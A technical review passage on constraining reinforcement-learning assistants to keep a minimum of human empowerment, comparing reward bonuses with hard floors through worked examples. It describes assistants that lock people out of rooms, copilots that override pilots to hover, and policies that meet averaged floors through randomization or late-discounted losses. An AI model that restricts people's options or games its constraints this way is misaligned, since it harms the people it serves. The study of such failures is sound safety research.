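# Enforcing a minimum on human empowerment with constrained reinforcement learning

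## What is a floor on a person's options, and why use one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behavior to collect more reward over time. An AI assistant trained this way is rewarded for doing a task, such as tidying a house or steadying an aircraft, and that reward need not reflect how much the person it works for can still do afterwards. A cleaning robot, for example, may finish sooner if it shuts everyone out of most of the rooms. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a toy simulation in which AI systems built to win a person's approval end up removing all of the person's options except those most likely to win that approval.

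A designer who wants to prevent this can add a bonus for the person's options to the assistant's task reward. Or the designer can set a minimum, the floor, and let the assistant pursue its task only in ways that keep the person's options at or above it. Nearly all research on assistants and human empowerment so far uses the bonus. The tools for a floor come from constrained reinforcement learning, which was developed for limiting things like collisions, motor torques and drug doses, so most of what researchers know about those tools comes from problems that don't involve people's options.

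### The assistant's decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) presents in its standard form. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person is and which doors are open. The assistant takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$, and the assistant receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

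In an assistance problem, the person and the assistant both act, and the next state depends on both actions. The assistant's policy is therefore part of the person's environment, and changing that policy can increase or decrease the effect of the same human action.

### Counting options in bits

The best-known measure of how much a person's actions matter is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. They borrowed it from information theory, where the capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information that can get through it. Here the input is what the person does and the output is the state that results:

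$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S'\mid s), \qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

$A$ is the person's sequence of actions over a chosen horizon, $S'$ is the state at the end of it, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the person's action sequences. The maximizing distribution is used to score the state and does not predict what anyone will do (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*).

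When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula depends only on how many outcomes the person can reach. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is zero, and the remaining term is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. That gives $\log_2 N$ for $N$ reachable outcomes. A person who can get to any of 8 rooms has 3 bits, and a person who can only stay put has 0. Noise lowers the value. For example, someone with two buttons, each of which produces the other's outcome 10% of the time, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

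Empowerment in this sense ignores habits. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a variant, effective empowerment, which takes the person and the assistant as they actually behave:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. They leave the maximum out of the formula because, in practice, a learning system has samples of current behavior but none of the best possible behavior. They also prove that, for a roughly rational person whose possible goals are spread evenly over all states, high effective empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees a certain level of average success at those goals.

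The difference between the two measures is large when they are used for a floor. Suppose a person in the house with 8 open rooms goes to the kitchen every morning. Their empowerment is 3 bits, but their effective empowerment is 0 because their action never varies. A floor on effective empowerment would therefore be violated even though every door is open. If they went to the kitchen half the time and split the other half equally among the other seven rooms, their effective empowerment would be about 2.4 bits.

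Neither measure mentions what the person might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. For each goal $g$ that a person $h$ could conceivably have, they define an attainment capability $C_h^g(s)$ between 0 and 1. It is the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, given a model of how people actually behave. The person's power is then

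$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

with an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1, for which they suggest 2. (The symbol $I_h$ is theirs and has nothing to do with mutual information.) A person who can reach any one of $k$ goals for sure has $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as the count above.

The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to outcomes the person can bring about reliably. Suppose a person chooses between two coin tosses, one leading to outcome 1 or 2 and the other to outcome 3 or 4. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the outcome always shows which toss the person chose. With $\zeta=2$, the goal-based measure is $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits, because the person can bring about any given outcome only half the time.

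The model of human behavior matters as well. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who tries to pick the option they want but sometimes errs, with $\beta_h$ measuring their reliability. They show that the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, which is 19 when $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$. Without discounting, this person has about 2.4 bits of goal-based power with 19 options but only about 0.75 bits with 200, although the channel capacity of 200 options is 7.6 bits. An assistant could therefore push someone below a 2-bit floor on goal-based power by offering too many options.

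The reverse failure, where the floor holds but the person has no useful options, is probably more worrying. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an interface can have unlimited channel capacity over things that are worthless for every goal the person might have, and that an assistant maximizing empowerment would choose it over an interface that lets the person attain every goal. In their simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and goal-based power were correlated but picked the same best state only about as often as a coin flip would. A floor could likewise be met in a house where all the doors are locked but a wall panel offers 1,024 color settings. If the state records the color of the lights, the person has 10 bits of empowerment, which satisfies any modest floor.

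### Paying the assistant for options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), trained assistants on a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, and the weight $c$ sets how much reward one unit of human empowerment is worth. Rewarding empowerment is attractive because the assistant does not have to guess what the person wants. In a grid world where movable blocks trapped a simulated person at the center, an assistant that tried to infer the goal from a list of every possible square got the person there in 50% of trials. It usually failed by pushing a block on top of the true goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials. When goal inference had a short and correct list of goals, it also succeeded every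 time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps compared with 4.8 for the empowerment assistant.

They then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a small craft between two flags. A learned copilot could change the player's inputs but could not see where the flags were. Each person played 50 episodes with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it, in balanced order and without knowing how the two differed. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without. Players also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

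The result is encouraging for assistance, but it is weaker evidence about people's options. The copilot's bonus was the spread of the craft's final positions in random simulated flights, an easily computed proxy for empowerment. Because the player and the copilot steer the same craft, the bonus measured how controllable the craft was for the two together. Some players remarked that the added stability reduced their sideways control.

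The study also shows that the bonus can fail when its weight is too high. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation and settled on 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, even though the pilot wanted to land. This is presumably because a craft in the air can still go to many places and a craft on the ground cannot, so with a large enough weight, every landing counts as a loss.

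Zhao, in a comment on a web forum, takes this failure as evidence of a general problem, because people do not always want as many options as possible. Tourists board a submarine for a deep dive, and environmentalists have themselves tied to trees. At some point people want to commit to a decision and live with it. Maximizing empowerment always works against such commitments, whereas a floor does so only when a commitment would take the person below the minimum. This seems a good argument for a floor over a bonus, but a strict floor would still keep the tourists out of the submarine unless the designer set it low or let people waive it.

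A bonus for one person's options also fails to account for other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines cases where helping a user reduces a bystander's options. A floor for the user alone would not protect the bystander either, but a designer could add a floor for each person.

### Setting a minimum instead

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the task reward as the only thing to maximize and moves everything else into side conditions. Write $b(s,a)$ for the bits of options the person has when the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ for the floor. The shortfall is $\ell(s,a)=\max(0,\,f-b(s,a))$, the number of bits by which the person is below the floor, and zero otherwise. With the shortfall as its cost, the problem is

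$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t \ell(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

The limit $d$ is the total shortfall the designer will tolerate. A shortfall is never negative, so with $d=0$ the policy must stay at or above the floor at every step it can reach. With a positive $d$, it may sometimes fall below the floor. The formula assumes that some policy meets the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it does not always hold.

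A small example shows how the floor differs from the bonus. Each morning, a home assistant picks one of three plans for the day's work. Plans that close off more of the house get more done. The person can always reach any open room, the rooms are the only outcomes that count, and in this basic version one morning's plan doesn't affect the next. The floor on the person's empowerment is 2 bits.

| Plan | Rooms the person can reach | Options (bits) | Task reward | Shortfall (bits) | Score with a bonus of c per bit |
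|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3c |
| Partial | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 + 2c |
| Blocked | 1 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

If each goal is to be in a particular room and we ignore discounting, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same 3, 2 and 0 bits, so what follows does not depend on which measure is used.

An assistant that ignores the person's options picks Blocked and earns a task reward of 12 per day. A floor that must be met every morning rules out Blocked, so the assistant chooses between the other two by task reward alone. It picks Partial and earns 3, which is 9 less per day than without the floor.

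No weight on a bonus would have made the assistant choose Partial. Partial beats Open only if $c$ is below 3, and it beats Blocked only if $c$ is above 4.5. As the designer raises the weight, the assistant stays with Blocked until $c$ reaches 4, where Blocked and Open tie at 12 and Partial scores 11. Above 4, it chooses Open. This is somewhat like the Lunar Lander copilot, which stopped helping people land at all when the bonus had too much weight. With other rewards, some weight would have picked Partial, but the designer cannot know that in advance, and the requirement they had in mind, "at least four rooms", does not specify an exchange rate.

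A bonus also protects people only until the task reward for restricting them gets large enough. Suppose the designer sets $c=5$. The scores are then 15 for Open, 13 for Partial and 12 for Blocked, so the assistant chooses Open and the person can go anywhere in the house. If the task then changes so that Blocked is worth 20 instead of 12, the same assistant with the same weight switches to Blocked. A floor does not depend on the task reward, so this change would leave it in place.

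One drawback of a floor is that it gives the assistant no reason to do better than the minimum. In the example, the assistant gains nothing by raising the person's options from 2 bits to 3. Whenever reward and options trade off smoothly, the best policy will sit right at the floor, so the minimum tends to become what people get. The help that Du and colleagues measured came from an assistant that was trying to increase control, so their study is not evidence that a floor would help anyone land. The designer also has to choose a number for the floor, and none of these theories supplies one. Two bits corresponds to four rooms in this house, but it is unclear what it would correspond to in someone's working life. The designer could combine a floor for protection with a small bonus for options above it, but would then have to choose both numbers.

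### What researchers have built so far

As of December 2026 no published study appears to have trained or run an assistant under a hard floor on human empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham make the clearest proposal, in just two lines. They build from individual power a long-term aggregate $L$, which covers all the people affected and all future times. A robot could optimize something else while using $L$ as a constraint, for instance that $L$ must not decrease over time, or must not fall below its value at the start. They warn that the problem might then have no solution. This worry is realistic because much of what happens in the world is irreversible, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about an earlier method that tried to keep an agent's initial state reachable. Heitzig and Potham then leave constraints aside and study robots that softly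 maximize $L$, meaning robots that favor actions with higher $L$ without always taking the highest. They choose soft maximization because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, which full maximization might damage. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also uses maximization.

A floor on an aggregate would not be a floor for each person. At any one moment the aggregate over people is $P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose three people have 1 bit each and $\xi=1$, the 2025 paper's example value. $P$ is then about −0.58. If one person drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, $P$ rises to about −0.32, so a rule that $P$ must not fall would allow this trade. The rule would block the trade with $\xi=2$, but could allow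 it again in a larger group.

Other work considers people's options but sets no hard limit on them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes that AI systems compute a person's future agency and be penalized for choices that reduce it, which is the weighted bonus with the sign reversed. For language models, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable stretches of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred that assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The method's threshold applies to how likely the next stretch of text is, and the programmer's options have no guaranteed minimum. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, suggests using empowerment as a safety filter during operation, but the empowerment is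 the robot's own, the filter works through penalties, and the text reports only expected results.

Hard limits have been used in systems that involve people, but on quantities other than the person's options. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained a Lunar Lander copilot to change the pilot's commands as little as possible, subject to a minimum on a general reward for not crashing. This puts the person's control in the objective and the floor on safety. It worked well, and 16 people who flew with the copilot landed successfully 90% of the time on average. This success rate is not comparable with the one from Du and colleagues, because the game's controls were different and the copilots were trained very differently. In a harder drone task, Schaff and Walter's copilot often overrode the pilot's commands to keep the drone stable, and more flights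 ran out of time. This resembles the hovering that Du and colleagues saw, even though this copilot was trained under a constraint. A constraint protects the quantity the designer puts in it, and this one did not include the pilot's control.

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) comes closest in form. It proves that a robot can act so that a person who behaves within certain assumptions always remains in a recoverable state, meaning they still have a safe way to continue. The guarantee applies at every step and concerns the person's own situation. But it can presumably be satisfied by leaving the person one safe way out, which counts as 0 bits of empowerment.

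In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) studies what protects a person from an AI that can only give advice. He defines the person's power as the value they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says. He shows that capping the share of behavior that follows the advice limits how much of this guaranteed value the person can lose, provided something outside the relationship sets the cap. The cap does not restore value that the adviser has already steered away. It also sets no minimum on the person's options, and the paper does not train an assistant. Oberman rejects empowerment as a measure for his purpose, arguing that the difference between two empowerment values cannot be read as the person's loss. A shortfall in bits is such a difference, and it measures how many doublings of the number of outcomes are missing, not how much the person minds.

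## Which floors can a constrained decision process express?

A constrained decision process can express any floor that can be written as a limit on total cost, provided each cost depends only on the state and the assistant's action. These floors include several different guarantees to the person, some of them weak. In general, they do not include a minimum on empowerment itself, because how much a person's actions matter depends on what the assistant will do.

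### Why fixed costs make the problem easy

Suppose the person's options $b(s,a)$, and so the shortfall $\ell(s,a)$, are fixed numbers that the designer can look up for each state and action. Suppose also that the person's own behavior is fixed, so that it forms part of the transition probabilities. A policy's reward and shortfall then depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records this:

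$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so $x(s,a)$ is a share of time, with early steps weighted more heavily than late ones. The average reward per step is $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the average shortfall is $\sum x(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$, and the whole problem becomes

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)\le (1-\gamma)\,d,$$

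$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The last line requires the time a policy spends in a state to match how often it starts there plus how often it arrives there. Because the objective and constraints are all linear, this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly and in reasonable time if there are not too many states and actions. They can also show when no policy meets the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues credit this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

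The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why the program can ignore memory without missing a better policy. Let $x$ be the occupancy measure of any policy, however it uses the past. A memoryless policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$ has the same occupancy measure, so it earns the same reward and causes the same shortfall.

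The best policy under a constraint may have to randomize, and the post gives an example in which every deterministic policy does much worse. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. However, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. With a single floor, the assistant needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

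The linear program above also requires the task reward and the floors to share one discount factor. A designer may well want to discount the person's future options less steeply than the task reward. The post cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard for $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints with different discount factors. The theorem doesn't establish whether the problem is also NP-hard with only one floor that has its own discount factor, but the linear program doesn't apply to that case.

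When there are too many states to list, learning algorithms replace the linear program but usually keep the same kind of constraint. The standard update that *CSPO* (2026) starts from still limits discounted totals of costs specified in advance.

### Four ways to write the floor

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, none of them specific to people's options. Four ways of writing a floor matter most here, and the three-plan house example shows how much they differ. In this example, each plan's share of days is its occupancy measure, and the floor is 2 bits.

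| What the designer requires | Best policy | Task reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Options average at least 2 bits | Open on 2/3 of days, Blocked on 1/3 | 4 |
| Options are below 2 bits on at most 10% of days | Partial on 90%, Blocked on 10% | 3.9 |
| Shortfall averages at most 0.2 bits | Partial on 90%, Blocked on 10% | 3.9 |
| Options are at least 2 bits every day | Partial every day | 3 |

A floor on the average is the most natural one to write down, but probably the worst choice. Open gives 3 bits, 1 more than the floor, so two Open days make up for one Blocked day, which gives 0 bits. This mix averages exactly 2 bits and earns an average reward of $\tfrac13\times 12=4$, more than the 3 that Partial earns every day. The assistant therefore meets the requirement even though the person cannot leave one room about ten days a month. To do this, the assistant cannot keep to one plan every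 day. It has to randomize, or follow a rotation such as Open, Open, Blocked and remember where it is in the cycle. The 2020 post remarks that randomized decisions are hard to defend where people expect accountability and explanations, which presumably applies when a person finds out each morning whether they can leave the room.

Counting violations scores each day 1 if options are below the floor and 0 otherwise, so an Open day earns no more credit than a Partial day. But the count ignores how far below the floor options fall. Under a 10% limit, a day on a fourth plan that leaves three rooms open (1.58 bits) would use as much of the allowance as a day on Blocked. The constraint therefore gives an assistant that is going to break the floor no reason to limit how far below it goes.

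A limit on total shortfall takes into account how far empowerment falls below the floor. If the average shortfall can be at most 0.2 bits, the assistant could use Blocked on 10% of days or the three-room plan on about 48%. The earlier constraint used this form, which seems the best of the three that allow violations. It still has two gaps, which the other averaged forms share.

One gap comes from discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, the days after the first 230 carry a combined weight of just under 10%. An assistant could meet the floor for 230 days, choose Blocked every day from then on, and stay within the limit in either of the middle rows of the table. In this house, a linear program would return a memoryless policy instead. But where the assistant can make lasting changes, losses that arrive late carry little weight for the same reason.

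The other gap comes from averaging over starting states. In the post's two-state example, a policy that breaks the limit whenever it starts in one of the states still passes if it starts there at most half the time. For an assistant working in many homes, an average shortfall of 0.2 bits could mean that one household in ten gets Blocked every day.

A condition on every state closes both gaps. In the linear program, it sets $x(s,a)=0$ wherever $b(s,a)<f$, which amounts to a shortfall limit of zero. Wachi and colleagues distinguish a condition on the expected cost at each step from one that must hold with probability 1. A lottery each morning between Open and Blocked, with odds of two to one, gives an expected 2 bits every morning, so only the probability-1 version rules it out. Enforcing that version while a learned policy is running takes an additional mechanism, such as a shield, and limits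 on the probability or severity of rare losses need their own methods.

An intermediate form of floor limits the total cost of every individual run, rather than the average over runs. Wachi and colleagues show that this limit becomes a step-by-step condition if the assistant keeps track of the remaining budget. If the person's house has a budget of 4 bits of shortfall per 30-day month, without discounting, and each Blocked day uses 2, then after two Blocked days the assistant has to choose Open or Partial until the month ends. It earns 108 over the month, compared with 90 for Partial throughout, and no household can have more than two Blocked days.

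### When the measure depends on the assistant's policy

So far $b(s,a)$ has been a fixed number, which is right for the three-plan house if the person learns the morning's plan before deciding where to go. Suppose instead that they must choose a destination before the assistant has drawn between Open and Blocked at two-to-one odds. If they aim for one of the seven other rooms, they get there two thirds of the time and otherwise stay where they are. Their empowerment is $\tfrac23\log_2 7\approx 1.87$ bits. The lottery that exactly met the averaged floor is now below it, although neither plan has changed.

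This happens because the assistant is part of the channel. If it follows policy $\pi_R$, the channel from the human action $a^H$ to the next state is

$$P_{\pi_R}(s'\mid s,a^H)=\sum_{a^R}\pi_R(a^R\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R).$$

Changing the policy changes the channel, so the effective empowerment used in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* shifts throughout training. The effect can be large. In the grid worlds of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, assistance lowered a bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of generated maps, depending on the conditions. Even on the same maps, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective.

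A case with two buttons shows what this does to a floor. The person presses left or right, and a light comes on at the left or right. Assistant A honors the press and assistant B reverses it. Under either one, the outcome reveals the press perfectly, so the person has 1 bit. Now let the assistant toss a fair coin at every press, out of the person's sight, to decide whether to act as A or as B. Each light comes on half the time whatever the person does, and they have 0 bits. If the assistant acts as A with probability $q$, the empowerment is

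$$\mathcal{E}(q)=1-h(q),\qquad h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

With a floor of half a bit, the assistant must act as A either at least 89% or at most 11% of the time.

The result depends on the coin staying hidden. Someone who saw it before pressing would have 1 bit of empowerment again. The state must also not record the coin afterwards. If it does, the outcome and the coin together reveal the press, and the formula gives 1 bit even though the person could not choose which light came on.

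What happens with the buttons is an instance of a general fact: for a fixed distribution over inputs, mutual information is convex in the channel, so mixing two channels never yields more than the average of the two. The lecture notes *lecture 25* prove it with an auxiliary coin toss. Let $Z$ be a coin, independent of the person's action $A$, that selects channel 1 with probability $\lambda$ and channel 2 otherwise. Splitting the information that $S'$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $A$ in two different orders gives

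$$I(A;S',Z)=\underbrace{I(A;Z)}_{0}+I(A;S'\mid Z)=\lambda I_1+(1-\lambda)I_2,$$

$$I(A;S',Z)=I(A;S')+I(A;Z\mid S')\ \ge\ I(A;S').$$

Therefore $I(A;S')\le\lambda I_1+(1-\lambda)I_2$. Empowerment is the maximum of $I(A;S')$ over input distributions, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so empowerment satisfies the same inequality.

This inequality allows a hidden mixture of two policies that each give the person at least 2 bits at a given step to give less than 2. A ceiling would not have this problem, since mixing policies that give at most 2 bits cannot give more. The policies that meet a floor therefore need not form a convex set and may fall into separate pieces, as with the buttons. A linear program cannot describe such a set. Searching it step by step can also fail, because $\mathcal{E}(q)$ is flat at $q=\tfrac12$. Training that starts from an even mix, as untrained policies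 often do, would have no gradient to follow.

The occupancy measure $x$ no longer determines the person's empowerment. Suppose one assistant tosses its coin once and then acts as A or B for good, while another tosses its coin at every press. Both have the same occupancy measure, half A and half B. With the first assistant, the person learns from a single press which behavior they are dealing with, and they have 1 bit of empowerment from then on. With the second, they have 0 bits at every press. No constraint on $x$ can therefore allow one assistant and forbid the other.

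Learning algorithms run into a related problem. The update in *CSPO* uses the distribution of the old policy's costs over states and actions to predict how a new policy would change the total cost. The formula for this prediction assumes that the cost function stays the same. If the cost is a shortfall that changes with the policy, the prediction omits the change in cost for the same states and actions, which is the entire effect of switching from A to the coin.

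### Making the floor workable again

The simplest remedy is for the designer to pick a reference policy for the assistant, such as standing still, and compute the person's options in each state as if the assistant would follow that policy from then on. The options are then fixed numbers, so the linear program is valid again. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a reference policy, for example one that acts at random, as a baseline for comparison. The remedy here goes further by making the reference policy part of the floor itself.

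A frozen measure covers what the assistant does to the world but not how it behaves. If the assistant locks a door, the measure drops because the person can reach fewer rooms even if the assistant then stands still. If it leaves every door open but steps into the doorway whenever the person approaches, the measure taken before it steps in is unaffected. The score also depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the two-button case, with A as the reference, the person scores 1 bit even while the real assistant tosses its coin. With a random reference, the person scores 0 bits whatever the real assistant does, so no policy could meet the floor.

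Alternatively, the designer can recompute the measure as the policy changes. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study decision problems in which the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot guided by their measure of human power faces such a problem. The usual method is repeated retraining, in which the designer deploys a policy, observes the resulting rewards and transitions, finds the best policy for them, and repeats. If the process converges, the final policy is stable, meaning that it is optimal for the environment it produces.

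A stable policy may not be optimal. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then the reward is $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$ for $b$, where $\epsilon$ is small and positive. Always taking $b$ is stable and gives an average reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time gives $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$, because taking $a$ occasionally raises the reward for $b$. But retraining moves the policy away from this mix, because $b$ has the higher current reward whenever $\theta>0$.

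They prove that retraining converges when the environment responds smoothly and a penalty that discourages extreme occupancy measures is strong enough. With 10 states, $\gamma=0.9$, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, their bound requires a penalty weight above 75,000, while rewards in such problems are typically around 1. This bound covers the worst case, so a smaller penalty may be enough in practice. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method that reaches the optimal policy instead of only a stable one. The method estimates how the true objective changes by trying slightly altered policies. It also needs a smooth response and a dominant penalty, and every state must be visited often enough.

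Empowerment does not satisfy the smoothness condition. In the two-button case, reversing 1 press in 100 lowers empowerment by about 0.08 bits, or 8 bits per unit of change in the policy. Reversing 1 in 1,000 lowers it by about 0.011 bits, or 11 per unit. The ratio keeps growing as the change shrinks, so no constant bounds it, and this happens exactly at the policies that give the person full control. Neither paper includes a cost limit that changes with the policy. If a designer scored the buttons under whichever policy was last in use, the score after A would be 1 bit and any replacement would pass, including the coin. Once the coin was in use, the score would be 0 and every replacement would fail, including A.

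A more promising idea is to drop mutual information and set a minimum success probability for each goal. Heitzig and Potham's attainment capabilities are nearly that already, and their robot does not need to know which goal the person has. Over a fixed number of steps, the probability that someone who wants $g$ gets it is

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid g)=\sum_{\tau\text{ reaching }g} p_g(\tau)\,w(\tau),\qquad w(\tau)=\prod_t \pi_R(a^R_t\mid\text{history up to }t).$$

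Each $\tau$ is one complete course of events. The factor $p_g(\tau)$ combines the probabilities of the world's transitions and of the actions of a person pursuing $g$, and the assistant has no influence on it. The weight $w(\tau)$ combines the probabilities of the assistant's own choices. These weights satisfy linear constraints much like those for occupancy, so requiring a minimum for every goal again gives a linear program. Convexity also follows directly. If two assistants each give every goal at least a 90% chance, then choosing between them with a hidden coin flip at the outset does too, because each goal's chance is then an average of two numbers that are both at least 90%.

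The assistant needs memory for this. Copying a policy's occupancy measure, as before, would yield a different memoryless policy for each goal, but the assistant doesn't know the goal and can follow only one policy. The program therefore has to range over histories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the person and the assistant each have two choices per step, there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps.

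It also matters that the model of the person does not react to the assistant's policy. Heitzig and Potham assume this on the grounds that people can't observe a policy, though their model lets people adapt to the robot's past actions. In the button example, someone who always presses the side they want succeeds with probability $q$, so a 90% minimum means $q\ge 0.9$. Someone who knows $q$ and presses whichever button is more reliable succeeds with probability $\max(q,1-q)$. The minimum then also allows $q\le 0.1$, and the set of allowed values is in two pieces again.

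Separate minimums for each goal can't require access to four rooms without specifying which four, either. Combining the goals into a single number brings back the original difficulty. Suppose one assistant reliably gets the person to the kitchen but never the garden, and another does the reverse. Counting the room the person is already in, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives 1 bit for each assistant. If a hidden coin toss chooses between the two, it gives $\log_2(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)\approx 0.58$ bits.

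Success probabilities are averages, so good days can make up for bad ones here too. In the three-plan house, a 50% minimum for each of the eight rooms lets the assistant choose at random between Open and Blocked each day and earn 6 a day. Raising the minimum to 90% cuts that to 1.2 and still confines the person to one room on one day in ten. The 90% minimum also rules out using Partial every day, which would earn more and never confine the person to one room. A designer might do better to combine two of these remedies, using a zero-shortfall floor under a frozen measure to limit what the assistant does to the house and goal minimums to govern how it responds to the person's commands.

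## How does Lagrangian training keep the floor, and when does it fail to?

Lagrangian training penalizes the assistant for letting human empowerment fall below the floor, and adjusts the penalty weight until the assistant complies. If the floor applies to an average of fixed measurements and some policy exceeds it by a margin, a correct weight exists. But several policies can score equally well under that weight, including some that fall below the floor, and training may stop at one of those.

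### A price that training adjusts

Take the floor on average options first. The Lagrangian adds to the task reward the margin by which the person's options exceed the floor, multiplied by a number $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(b(s_t,a_t)-f\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

This $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price in reward of one bit. Both terms are discounted totals, so together they are the total of a single reward, $r+\lambda(b-f)$, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize. Training then alternates between two steps:

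$$\pi_{k+1}\approx\arg\max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(f-\bar b_{k+1})\big).$$

Here $\bar b_{k+1}$ is the average of the person's options under the new policy and $\eta$ is a step size. The first step improves the policy while holding the Lagrange multiplier fixed. The second raises the multiplier if options average less than the floor and lowers it if they average more. For a limit on average shortfall, the limit minus the shortfall replaces $b-f$ in both steps. In practice few algorithms find the best policy before each multiplier update. They take small policy steps and even smaller multiplier steps, so the multiplier is nearly constant while the policy adapts.

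With $\lambda$ held fixed, the Lagrangian objective is equivalent to the weighted bonus that Du and colleagues used, because subtracting $\lambda f$ changes every policy's score by the same amount. The Lagrangian method therefore searches for a bonus weight that the designer would otherwise have to choose. Like the bonus, it can't make a policy optimal if no weight does.

### When does a correct price exist?

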